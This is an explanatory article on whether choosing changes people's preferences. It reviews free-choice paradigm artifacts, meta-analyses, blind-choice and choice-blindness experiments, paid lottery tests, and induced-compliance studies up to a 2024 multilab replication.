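Suppose a woman rates pears and plums 6 each. She then chooses between the pears and something she rated 8, and between the plums and something she rated 4. She will probably reject the pears and take the plums. If choosing and rejecting things changes how much she likes them, she should then like the plums more than the pears. She never chose between the pears and the plums, so her choices seem to reveal nothing about which of the two she already preferred.

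Izuma and Murayama objected that the choices do reveal something about preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues dropped all four items from the analysis if either choice went the unexpected way. A woman who takes the pears over an item she rated 8 probably likes pears more than her 6 suggested, and one who gives up the plums for an item she rated 4 probably likes plums less than her 6 suggested. Dropping these cases leaves people who tend to prefer plums to pears, and their second ratings will show this preference even if nobody's liking has changed.

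The artifact should be largest when the items in a pair have similar ratings, because the choice then reveals most about which one the person already preferred. Izuma and Murayama point out that spread in the experiment generally shrank as the gap between a pair's ratings grew. This fits their objection, but dissonance theory also predicts less change after easier choices, so the pattern does not show that the artifact explains the result.

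Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also ran an analysis that avoids the objection. They kept every item and labelled it chosen or rejected according to what the first ratings predicted, even when the person chose differently. These labels contain no information from the choices, so fixed preferences should produce no spread on average. The spread was still significant, and Izuma and Murayama accept this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

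The second analysis understates the effect. If choosing an item raises its rating by 0.2, rejecting an item lowers its rating by 0.2, and 15 per cent of choices go the unexpected way, the true spread is 0.40 but the analysis will show 0.28. Neither analysis rules out the possibility that the comparison alone might have changed how good each fruit seemed, since the woman saw the pears next to something better and the plums next to something worse.

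### Three pooled estimates

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. The table shows three such averages for the free-choice paradigm. The first is from Kenworthy and colleagues (2011), and Izuma and Murayama use it for comparison. The last column converts each d into the chance that a randomly picked person who chose shows more spread than a randomly picked person from the comparison group, assuming spread follows a bell curve. With no effect, the chance would be 50 per cent.

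| Pooled estimate | Studies | Cohen's d | 95 per cent interval | Chance that the chooser shows more spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenworthy and colleagues, uncorrected | 18 | 0.61 | 0.55 to 0.66 | 67% |
| Izuma and Murayama, corrected | 4 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.42 | 57% |
| Enisman and colleagues, corrected | 43 | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.49 | 61% |

Izuma and Murayama combined the only four results they had: Chen and Risen's two art-print experiments, the brain-imaging experiment, and a blind-choice experiment, *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010). None was significant at the usual level on a two-tailed test, but the combined result was. The four effects varied no more than expected by chance, though with four small experiments, sizable differences could go undetected.

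One of the four effect sizes was partly a guess. When an experiment compares two scores from the same person, the standard deviation of the differences depends on how strongly the scores correlate. Suppose the average difference is 0.3 and each score has a standard deviation of 1. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 1. If they correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation of the differences falls to 0.63, and dividing the average difference by that gives 0.47 instead of 0.3. Izuma and Murayama needed the correlation to convert such results to a common scale. They did not have it for the blind-choice experiment, so they used the one from the brain-imaging experiment.

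The corrected estimates are two-fifths and two-thirds of the uncorrected one, so between a third and three-fifths of the effect in the older studies may have been artifact. This is only a rough guide, because the older studies used different items and comparisons, which may explain some of the gap.

Kenworthy and colleagues found that guilt alone could explain the size of the effect in the other kinds of dissonance experiment, including induced compliance, but not in free-choice studies. Izuma and Murayama thought this made sense if the artifact had distorted the free-choice results. It may also be that few people feel guilty about rejecting a household product.

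The two corrected estimates do not conflict. Their intervals overlap, and the difference of 0.14 is only about one and a half times its standard error, assuming the two pools are independent. Enisman and colleagues' estimate deserves more weight because it draws on 2,191 people and more than ten times as many studies as the other.

### What an effect of 0.40 looks like

If d is 0.40, about 66 per cent of people who have chosen show more spread than the average person in the comparison group, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The two groups overlap by about 84 per cent, so nobody could tell from one person's ratings whether she had chosen before or after giving them.

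In Chen and Risen's second experiment, where the effect was almost exactly this size, choosing widened the gap between two art prints by one place in a ranking of fifteen. That is enough to reorder two prints a person likes about equally, but far too little to make her prefer one she had ranked near the bottom. The snack experiments found no effect after easy choices. Together, these results suggest that choosing mostly separates options that were already close.

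The 0.40 also includes any change in liking that comes from comparing the two items rather than from committing to one. Only the people who choose early have compared the items carefully before they rate them again.

### Could the corrected estimate still be too high?

The average effect of 0.40 across 43 studies could be wrong if the studies failed to remove the artifact, if unpublished studies differ from the published ones, or if the original analyses were flexible enough to favour positive results.

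Enisman and colleagues pooled studies that had corrected the free-choice paradigm in various ways. This variety helps in testing whether choosing has any effect, because an error in one correction need not appear in another. But it makes the exact size of the effect harder to interpret, because different corrections can leave different errors. For example, the implicit-choice design overestimates the effect when the experimenter drops the unexpected choices and underestimates it when she keeps them. A blind choice also measures something slightly different from an ordinary one, because people who cannot identify the options cannot compare them.

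The rate-rate-choose control is accurate only if late choices are as noisy as early ones. Sharot and colleagues noted that people's ratings become less noisy as they gain experience with the scale. If their choices become more consistent too, the control understates the effect of choosing, as it does when tastes drift. The control overstates the effect if people are bored by the end of the session and choose carelessly. Izuma and Murayama raised this worry about Sharot and colleagues' follow-up, in which the late choices came roughly three years after the early ones.

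With the two equally rated posters, a true gap of 1 point and an 80 per cent chance of choosing the preferred one gave an artifact of 0.6 points. Suppose this describes the early choosers, and the standard deviation of spread is 1.2 points. A false effect of d = 0.40 is then 0.48 points. To produce it, the artifact among late choosers would have to be 0.12 points, so with the same true gap they would have to choose the item they prefer only 56 per cent of the time. That would be a large drop within one session, and Chen and Risen found no sign of it when they checked how often early and late choosers went against their own rankings.

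Experiments that average over many pairs are more vulnerable to this problem, because averaging makes the standard deviation smaller. If the standard deviation is 0.6 points, a fall from 80 to 68 per cent would be enough to produce the whole effect. Boredom could conceivably cause such a fall in a long session with hundreds of trials. Experimenters could test for this by repeating some pairs early and late in the session and checking how often people give the same answer.

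Enisman and colleagues used several meta-analytic methods, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that publication bias explains the effect. Tests for publication bias often miss it, but here the bias would have to be large to explain the effect. If researchers had left 43 more studies of similar size unpublished, and those studies had found no effect on average, the combined estimate would still be about 0.20. About 23 such studies would lower it to Izuma and Murayama's 0.26.

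Flexible analysis is harder to dismiss as a source of inflation. The 43 studies averaged 51 people each. An experimenter who divides 51 people into two groups has less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 0.40. She can also choose how close two ratings must be to count as a hard choice, whether to test spread or each item separately, and whether to use a one-tailed test. Analysing small studies in whichever way looked best would inflate the average effect even if every study were published. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, removes most of this freedom.

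*Does choice change preferences?* reports a large preregistered online experiment, which the journal evaluated before data collection. The experiment tests whether merely having chosen an option makes people choose it again later, so it is more relevant to arbitrary choices than to choices people make because they prefer something.

Some recent evidence also suggests that the answer depends on how researchers measure preference. In *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change* (2021), 48 people made repeated choices among a set of items and then rated them. They rated the items they had chosen often no higher than those they had chosen rarely. Even people with fixed preferences should give higher ratings to the items they choose more often, because the same liking guides both, so the result is not simply evidence against preference change. It suggests that ratings and choices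 measured different things in that task, much as liking ratings and bids seemed to do in Melbourne.

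## Does an arbitrary choice change what people like?

Suppose a woman rates Greece and Thailand equally, then picks one by pressing a button without knowing which button stands for which country. Her choice is arbitrary because its outcome carries no information about what she preferred beforehand. If her preferences stayed fixed, her later ratings of the chosen and rejected countries would not differ on average. If she later rates the chosen country higher, the change must come from having picked it or from believing that she did.

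Arbitrary choices are therefore the clearest test of whether choosing changes preferences, because they leave no artifact to correct for. But it is hard to make people choose arbitrarily and still feel that they have chosen. To do this, experimenters have hidden the options, secretly swapped the outcome, or made one option so obviously better that nearly everyone takes it.

### Holidays that never appeared on the screen

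For *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and two colleagues asked 21 adults to rate 80 holiday destinations from 1 to 6 by how happy they would be to holiday there the next year. The researchers said the study was about subliminal decision making and showed each participant a published article on the subject from their laboratory. The names of two destinations would supposedly flash up side by side for 2 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously, and participants would press a button for the one they preferred.

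In fact the screen showed only strings of symbols. After she pressed left or right, two destinations appeared, with a star above the one on the side she had picked. She had usually rated the two equally. After making all her choices, she rated the 80 destinations again.

Sharot and colleagues found that ratings of the chosen destinations rose (p < .03) and ratings of the rejected ones did not change. The rise was small, at most about 0.12 points on the six-point scale. The spread between chosen and rejected destinations fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p < .1).

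Another 19 people saw both names and then a star beside the one a computer had picked at random. They pressed the button on that side, making the same movement as the first group, but their ratings did not change. Because strings of symbols often stand in for swear words, Sharot and colleagues wondered whether the strings had given the first group's choices extra emotional force. They showed the strings to 20 more people, again with a computer choosing, and found no change in ratings.

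A stepwise regression on all three groups suggested that ratings shifted only when people believed they had made the choice themselves (p < .01). Stepwise regression tries several combinations of explanatory variables and keeps the one that fits best, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that this design escapes the selection artifact, but others doubt that it involves a choice. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) cites Holden's objection that a task in which people never compare the options is too far from real decision making.

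The cover story also limits what we can conclude from the result. Participants thought they had perceived the names unconsciously, so each arbitrary choice would have seemed to them to reveal their own tastes. Sharot and colleagues suggest that people probably also become more committed to a destination after sticking a pin in a map, or to a course of action after tossing a coin. Their experiment can't show this, because someone who tosses a coin knows that the outcome has nothing to do with what she likes.

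### Toys in a stocking

The sticker experiment with four-year-olds was hard to interpret because a child's first choice revealed which sticker she liked. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, removed that information by making the first choice blind.

Researchers showed 96 four-year-olds three plastic toys that differed only in colour. The experimenter put two of the toys in one stocking and the third in another, out of the child's sight. The child could then see the toys' outlines but not their colours. Half the children reached into the stocking with two toys and chose one without peeking. For the other half, the experimenter pulled one toy towards the opening and asked the child to take it. A second experimenter, who did not know which stocking had held two toys, then asked the child to choose a toy from either stocking.

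If preferences were fixed, half the children should go to the second stocking after a blind first choice. Of the 48 children who had chosen, 32 did (67 per cent, p = .029), compared with 17 of the 48 who had not (35 per cent).

The difference between the groups was significant (p = .002), but nearly half of it arose because the children who had not chosen tended to prefer the toy left behind. Egan and colleagues suggest that these children wanted it more because someone had denied them the choice, a response psychologists call reactance. Comparing the children who chose with 50 per cent is therefore a better way to measure the effect of choosing than comparing them with the other group.

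Izuma and Murayama report a more basic objection from Risen and Chen, which is that the second choice was also blind. A child who avoided the first stocking did not know whether it still held the red toy or the blue one, so her choice could not show that she now liked red less. At most, she was avoiding whatever she had left behind.

In the second experiment, seven capuchin monkeys watched an experimenter appear to bury two Skittles of different colours in a box of wood shavings. The experimenter secretly kept one back, let the monkey dig up the other, and then pretended to find the missing one. The monkey had no real choice but may have thought it did. Over the next ten choices between the colour they had missed and a new one, the monkeys took the new colour 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when the experimenter had openly buried only one Skittle.

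Egan and colleagues reported one-tailed p-values of .055 for the 60 per cent and .03 for the difference. Two-tailed tests would give about .11 and .07. Risen and Chen also pointed out that if choosing changes preferences, each of the ten test choices could have changed them further, so the 60 per cent does not measure the effect of the first choice alone.

Studies of younger children have had conflicting results. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* (2020) reports seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. According to Medical Xpress (2020), a baby picked one of two toys and then chose between the rejected toy and a new one. The babies reliably chose the new toy when they had made the first choice themselves, but not when the researchers had made it for them.

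Fixed preferences would produce the same contrast, as they would with the stickers, so the contrast does not rule out the artifact. The experimenters still concluded from the whole series that neither novelty nor existing liking explained the babies' choices.

*Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* (Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study in which 200 children aged 16 to 36 months made a blind choice between two toys. Children older than about 26 months preferred a neutral toy to the one they had discarded, and preferred the one they had chosen to a neutral toy. A preference for novelty can't explain both results. In the younger children, the study found evidence against any effect of choice on preference.

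A conference abstract on the same study, *2-year-old children, but not 1-year-olds, show blind choice-induced preferences*, reports a Bayes factor of 12.5 for the effect developing between the ages of one and two, meaning the results were 12.5 times as likely if it develops then as if it does not. Some of what the earlier experimenters saw in infants may therefore have been an artifact, or rejecting an option may affect babies only if they can see what they are rejecting.

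### Receiving the face one rejected

In blind-choice experiments, people don't know what they are choosing. Johansson and colleagues instead let people choose freely, then presented the option they had rejected as the one they had chosen. This method relies on choice blindness, the failure to notice such a switch.

Forty people, mostly students, looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each pair. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then slid a photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain choosing it. In three of those six, selected at random, the experimenter had used a card trick to swap in the other face. The participant then rated both faces from 1 to 10. After all 15 pairs, participants chose between the same faces again, with no tricks, and finally rated every face on its own.

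Only a third of the swaps were detected, even counting participants who said nothing until the end, when they told the experimenter that something had seemed odd. In most cases, participants explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

| Measure | Received the face they chose | Received the face they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings, originally chosen face minus rejected face | +1.49 | −0.35 |
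| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% |
| Final ratings, originally chosen face minus rejected face | +1.2 | +0.2 |

When the experimenters did not swap the faces, people picked the same face again 93 per cent of the time, so they were not simply indifferent. After a swap, many switched to the face they had originally rejected. Most of the change in the final ratings was a rise in the rating of that face, and the rating of the face they had originally chosen did not fall significantly. But on average they still rated their original choice slightly higher, so the swap removed most of their preference without reversing it.

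These figures include the swaps that people noticed. When people didn't notice the swap, only 44 per cent picked the same face again, compared with 83 per cent when they did. But people with a strong preference are probably also more likely to notice a swap, so the 44 per cent may overstate a swap's effect on an average preference.

Johansson and colleagues also grouped the trials by whether participants had received the left or right face. Because half the pairs were swapped at random, which face participants received did not depend on which they preferred. If their preferences were fixed, the two groups' ratings would not differ on average. In the final ratings, participants rated the left face 0.9 points above the right one if they had received the left, and 0.1 points below it if they had received the right. This one-point difference gives d = 0.73, which Johansson and colleagues describe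 as considerably stronger than the 0.26 that Izuma and Murayama found for free-choice experiments.

The 0.73 is not comparable with the pooled estimate of 0.40, because it compares people pushed towards the left face with people pushed towards the right one and so counts the push twice. A free-choice experiment counts it only once, since it compares people who have chosen with people who have not. Half of 0.73 is about 0.37, which is close to 0.40, although the standard deviations in the two kinds of experiment measure somewhat different things. The statistical tests also treat the 240 trials as independent, though they came from only 40 people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

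Familiarity might explain the change in preference, because a swap makes people look longer at the face they rejected, and people tend to like things more as they become familiar. Johansson and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment. Some participants went through the card trick without the ratings, and swaps reduced the share who picked the same face again from 83 to 62 per cent. Others were openly given the face they had rejected and looked at it for ten seconds, which reduced the share from 88 to 78 per cent.

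They concluded that exposure cannot be the mechanism, because 62 per cent is significantly lower than 78. Exposure probably isn't the whole explanation, but looking at the rejected face may account for part of the change. With 60 trials of each kind, the difference between a fall of 22 points and a fall of 10 could easily be due to chance.

The participants had also explained their supposed choices aloud, and Johansson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of believing one has chosen from the effect of giving reasons. Still, participants in the swapped trials came to like a face more without having chosen it, so believing that one has made a choice and defending it seems to be enough to change a preference.

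### Paid choices between lotteries

The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Georg Granic thought this evidence was of little use to economists because most of it concerned hypothetical choices between vaguely described options, measured preference with ratings, and depended on deceiving people. The monkeys' choices were not hypothetical, however, since they ate their Skittles. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested the idea with real money and no deception.

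Each participant first made eight choices between a target lottery and another lottery that was plainly better or worse. For example, one target paid £4.70 with a 32 per cent chance and £1.50 otherwise. For some participants, the alternative had the same prizes but only a 27 per cent chance of the larger one, so anyone who wanted more money chose the target. For others, that chance was 37 per cent, so anyone who wanted more money rejected the target. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to face either worse alternatives throughout or better ones. This let them control what people chose without misleading them, and the choices gave no information about people's attitudes to risk.

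Participants then made eight choices, each between a target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse. For example, the target above was paired with a lottery offering a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing a lottery makes it more attractive, people who had chosen the targets should have picked them more often than people who had rejected them. At the end, the experimenters selected one of the sixteen choices at random and played the chosen lottery for real.

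| Earlier experience of the target lotteries | Participants | Targets chosen later, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose them | 298 | 6.05 |
| Rejected them | 288 | 6.02 |
| Had not seen them | 95 | 6.06 |

People who had chosen the targets picked them 0.4 percentage points more often than people who had rejected them, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −3 to +4 points. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned for 650 people in these two groups but analysed 586, because they excluded 132 who had taken an obviously worse lottery at least once. Including them did not change the result. With a sample of 586, the chance of detecting an effect is about 76 per cent for d = 0.2 and close to 100 per cent for d = 0.4.

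However, most of the later choices were not close. In half the pairs, the target had a clearly higher average payout at little extra risk, and people took it almost nine times in ten, so a small increase in its appeal would rarely have changed the outcome. In the four harder pairs, people took the target about 62 per cent of the time. The estimated effect of having chosen it was 2.7 points larger in these pairs than in the easy ones, with a margin of error of about five points. That gives no sign of an effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one among people who were nearly indifferent.

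The main theories may also not predict an effect here. A person who takes a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 over a 27 per cent chance of the same prize gives up nothing, so she should feel no dissonance. She also knows why she took it, so she should learn nothing new about her tastes by looking back at the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge the first point and treat choices that involve giving something up as a separate question. But they argue that their experiment should still have produced the effect as psychologists usually describe it.

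The experiment is evidence against the broad claim that people come to like whatever they choose, because an effect that automatic should have shown up. It is much weaker evidence against dissonance or self-perception, because neither gives a clear reason to expect a change here. Participants may also have failed to recognise a target when it came back, since each lottery was a set of odds and prizes among many similar ones. People who had never seen the targets chose them as often as everyone else, which fits that possibility.

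### Prices that start from an irrelevant number

People's valuations can start from an arbitrary number even when they don't choose between options. In "Coherent Arbitrariness" (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked American business students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of several products at that price, then stated the most they would pay for it.

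Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered, on average, more than three times as much for a cordless keyboard as those in the lowest fifth. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one. The overall level of their prices was arbitrary, but the prices were consistent with one another, so someone who saw only one student's prices would have found nothing odd about them.

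Later experiments found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) used a similar procedure and found very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and none on prices for lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much money they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

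So the original size of the effect is doubtful. The students' first answers also only loosely resembled choices, and the random number they had been given could have influenced their prices even if they had never answered yes or no. The work is better evidence that people lack a fixed price for many goods than that choosing changes what they value. This may be one reason the lottery experiment found no effect, since someone choosing between stated odds and prizes is harder to sway than someone deciding what a keyboard is worth to her.

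### Why some experiments find a change and others do not

| Experiment | What people chose between | What the chooser thought settled the choice | Stakes | Later preference for the chosen option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharot and colleagues, blind choice | Names of destinations | Her own unconscious perception | None | Slightly higher |
| Sharot and colleagues, computer's choice | Names of destinations | The computer | None | No change |
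| Egan and colleagues, children | Toys of unseen colour | Her own blind pick | A toy to play with | Not measured, but avoided what was left |
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | Her own taste | None | Much higher for the face received |
| Alós-Ferrer and Granic | Stated odds and prizes | Plainly better odds or prizes | Money | No change |

The lottery experiment differs in several ways from the experiments that found an effect, so we can't tell from its result alone which difference matters. Comparisons within a single study are more useful.

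The evidence best supports the idea that preferences change when people feel they have made the choice themselves. Adults' ratings did not change when a computer chose for them, children did not avoid the remaining toy when an adult had picked the first one, and babies did not avoid a toy that researchers had passed over when choosing for them. Each comparison has weaknesses, but none of the studies found that simply labelling an option as chosen was enough to change preferences.

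Real stakes are a less convincing explanation. In an experiment with real money, Voigt and colleagues found changes in what people would pay for snacks, so money doesn't always remove the effect. However, the choices in this experiment were ordinary ones, and arbitrary choices may work differently.

How well people know what the options are worth to them probably matters more. People can't look up how happy a week in Thailand would make them, but they can see a lottery's odds and prizes. The faces were also in plain view, though, and people chose between them very consistently until the experimenters intervened. Uncertainty about what the options are worth may therefore make preferences easier to change, but it may not be necessary.

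People may also respond to what a choice seems to reveal about them. Participants who thought they had perceived a destination unconsciously, or had picked the more attractive face, had reason to take the choice as a sign of their tastes, while those who took the better lottery did not. This would account for most of the adult results, but it is an interpretation after the fact, and none of these experiments varied what the choice seemed to reveal while keeping everything else the same. It also fits the children's results poorly, because they knew they had reached into the stocking without looking.

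The most informative case would be an adult who makes a choice herself and knows it is arbitrary. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment by Coppin and colleagues that comes close. Participants received money and decided before each trial whether to spend some of it, without knowing which odour they were about to smell. They later rated the odours they had paid for as more pleasant and the free ones as less pleasant. Johansson and colleagues attribute this to the payment, since people often value what they have paid for, and the participants were not choosing between two odours. In a cleaner test, people would pick one of two sealed snacks, be told plainly that the pick does not reflect their tastes, and then bid real money on both.

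## Do people come round to a view they have argued for?

Induced compliance studies start with an opinion people already hold, whereas the free-choice paradigm starts with options they like about equally. Experimenters lead people to say or write something against their opinion, then measure whether it has moved towards what they said.

### One dollar or twenty

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, ran the best-known version with 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour putting twelve spools on a tray, emptying it and refilling it, then another half hour giving 48 square pegs a quarter turn each, over and over. The experimenter sat beside him with a stopwatch, making notes, so that these tasks would seem to be the whole experiment.

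The experimenter then told each student that the study compared people who arrived knowing nothing about the tasks with people who had heard from an assistant that the tasks were enjoyable. With some embarrassment, he added that the assistant couldn't come that day. He offered some students 1 dollar and others 20 to take over, tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun, and stay on call in case the assistant was absent again. The next participant was a young woman working for the experimenters, who said that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most students assured her that it was very interesting. A control group did the tasks but told no lie.

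Finally, an interviewer asked each student to rate the experiment. The interviewer did not know which group the student was in, and the interview was supposedly part of a separate survey by the psychology department, so the student had little reason to keep up the lie.

| Average rating, from −5 to +5 | Told no lie | Lied for $20 | Lied for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | −0.05 | +1.35 |
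| Desire to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | −0.25 | +1.20 |

The psychologist Herbert Kelman had earlier reasoned that a larger reward should change people's opinions more. Festinger's theory predicts the reverse, because dissonance depends on the weighted share of a person's thoughts that conflict with what he did. Suppose the student's knowledge that the tasks were dull and his wish to help the experimenter each have a weight of 4. If 1 dollar adds 1 to the side supporting the lie, the conflicting share is 4 / 9, or 0.44. If 20 dollars add 8, it falls to 4 / 16, or 0.25. Twenty dollars is a good enough reason for lying but 1 dollar is not, and a student paid 1 dollar can reduce the conflict by deciding that the tasks were quite interesting after all.

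The two paid groups differed significantly in enjoyment (p = .03, d of about 0.70). The raw difference in their desire to take part again was just as large, but those ratings varied more and the difference was not significant (p = .15).

Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations, and two raters scored them for content, persuasiveness and time spent on the subject. The students who received 20 dollars scored slightly higher on every measure than those who received 1 dollar, so the result cannot be due to the 1-dollar students arguing harder and convincing themselves.

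### What happens when people refuse

The experimenters decided how much to offer each student, and only 3 of the 51 they asked to lie refused, which largely protects the comparison from the selection artifact. Kelman's experiment lacked this protection because more people complied when he offered a larger reward. Those who complied for a small one may already have been closer to the view he wanted them to express.

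Festinger and Carlsmith dropped 11 students from the analysis. Five had suspected the real purpose. Excluding the other six is more worrying, because their reaction to the request may have reflected how dull they found the tasks. Two of them had refused 20 dollars. Of the 27 students offered 1 dollar, one had refused, two had told the woman the truth, and one had asked for her phone number so that he could explain later. If these six had rated the tasks as the control group did on average, including them would have reduced the difference between the paid groups from 1.40 points to 1.14. Excluding them may therefore have enlarged the effect, but it probably did not create it.

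### Freedom to refuse

Later researchers varied people's freedom to refuse instead of their payment, because other theories could also explain the effect of payment. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. An experimenter asks students to write arguments for a policy they oppose, such as a rise in tuition fees. She reminds the high-choice group that they may refuse, and tells the low-choice group to begin. Because students who agreed freely cannot blame the experimenter for the essay, they should feel more dissonance than students who were told to write it, and move further towards the view they argued for.

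Refusals are a bigger problem in these experiments than they were at Stanford. In one computer-run experiment, about a quarter of the students dropped out. Researchers have also commonly excluded people who argued for their own side instead of the assigned one, which can remove up to about 20 per cent of a group. Both can bring back the selection artifact, because the strongest opponents are the most likely to drop out or be excluded.

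In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper recruited 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on their campus. Ten wrote in favour of the ban after being reminded that they could refuse, ten wrote in favour of it without much choice, and ten freely wrote against it. Croyle and Cooper measured the students' attitudes one to three weeks before the essay and again straight after it. The students who had freely argued for the ban moved furthest towards it, and Vaidis and colleagues calculate an effect of d = 2.40. With an effect that large, a randomly picked student from this group would have moved further than one picked from the others about 95 times in 100.

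Two meta-analyses of induced compliance give much smaller averages, 0.81 and 0.51, and even these may be too high. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists 104 earlier essay experiments, none of them preregistered, with an average of about 17 people per group. With two groups of 17, a difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If researchers mostly published their significant results, the published effects would be large even if the true effect were small.

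### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues based their replication on Croyle and Cooper's experiment. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students and worked in 14 languages. A journal approved the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

In 37 of the laboratories, students gave their opinions on several university policies at least a week beforehand. When they came in, they did an unrelated task and then read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. One laboratory used a policy of harder exams instead, and another used classes at 6 a.m.

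In the high-choice group, the experimenter said that taking part was completely voluntary, asked whether the student was willing, and had her sign a form. In the low-choice group, he told her to start. Both groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for the policy. Students in the third group were also told they could refuse, but they wrote a neutral essay suggesting other policies for future committees to examine. Croyle and Cooper's third group had defended their own opinion, which might have strengthened it.

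After writing, everyone rated how much they agreed with the policy. Vaidis and colleagues then excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose, would not be at the university the following year, or had been disturbed during the session. They also excluded one laboratory that had lost more than half its students. This left 3,822 students, 2,724 of whom had also given their opinion beforehand.

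| Average | High choice, argued for the policy | Low choice, argued for the policy | High choice, neutral essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Agreed with the policy before (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Agreed with the policy after (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in agreement | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
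| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The next table gives the size of the differences in agreement, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Cohen's d, agreement after the essay | Cohen's d, change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High choice against low choice | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) |
| High choice against neutral essay | 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |

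Freedom to refuse made no significant difference, although the reminder clearly made students feel freer (d = 0.77). The intervals exclude even the small effect of 0.20 that Vaidis and colleagues had planned to detect. The results did not differ significantly between laboratories, some of which had found the classic effect in earlier experiments.

These figures include students who refused to write or argued against the policy, who made up about 11 per cent of the high-choice group and 6 per cent of the low-choice group. When Vaidis and colleagues left them out, the effect of choice on final agreement rose from −0.03 to 0.015. The selection artifact would raise the effect in this way, but the change is far too small to account for the older results.

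Students who wrote the neutral essay became less opposed to the fee rise by about half a point on a nine-point scale, perhaps because it seemed less outrageous once they heard that a committee was considering it. The groups that argued for the policy moved roughly half a point further, so arguing for it can explain only about half of their shift. Their average rating afterwards was 2.60, which means they were still strongly opposed to the policy.

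The replication varied freedom of choice, not payment, so it does not directly test whether paying people $1 changes their opinions more than paying them $20. The evidence for that effect still comes from only 20 students in each group.

### Did the low-choice group feel unfree?

Sleegers and colleagues wrote *When Replication Fails* to answer the commentaries on their study. The most serious objection came from Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who pointed out that the low-choice group's average of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale. If these students felt moderately free, dissonance may have changed their attitudes as well as those of the high-choice group.

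Sleegers and colleagues checked 61 earlier studies and agreed that their own low-choice group had felt freer than most such groups. However, nine of the studies had reported even higher levels of perceived freedom in their low-choice groups, and their results had still been taken as support for dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues also noted that theorists have never agreed on how unfree a low-choice group must feel. Some think attitude change grows steadily with perceived freedom, while others think it appears only above some threshold.

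If the shift in attitude grows steadily with how free people feel, the objection fails, because the high-choice group felt two points freer than the low-choice group and should have shifted more. The objection is stronger if arguing for the policy shifts only people who feel free enough. If 80 per cent of the high-choice group and 50 per cent of the low-choice group felt that free, the high-choice group's shift of 0.53 points relative to the neutral group implies a shift of about 0.33 points for the low-choice group. The low-choice group shifted by 0.50 points. The predicted difference of 0.2 points between the two essay groups is at the upper edge of the range consistent with the data on attitude change, and the larger sample of final ratings makes it less likely still. The objection holds only if nearly as large a share of the low-choice group as of the high-choice group felt free enough.

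In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data according to how free each student reported feeling. Among those who had argued for the policy, only students who reported high freedom had moved towards it. Pauer and colleagues take this as support for the original theory. They also suggest that people now expect to have a choice because they are so often told that they have one, in consent forms and even in requests to accept browser cookies.

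But this comparison relies on how free students said they felt, which was not randomly assigned. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students who strongly opposed the fee rise may have felt less free when writing for it and also been harder to persuade. Feeling free would then be associated with attitude change without causing it. The randomly assigned reminder is a better test, and it made students feel considerably freer but did not affect their attitudes. Pauer and colleagues also found that, among people who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer had moved less towards the policy, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

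Other objections concerned the procedure. According to Sleegers and colleagues, the Harmon-Joneses suggested that masks and worries about COVID-19, or a nervous experimenter, might have given students something else to blame for their discomfort. They also thought the essays were too long and that the unrelated task at the start might have made the fee question seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that students wrote for only a few minutes, and that an effect that a short task can remove would rarely appear in daily life, where people are almost always doing something beforehand.

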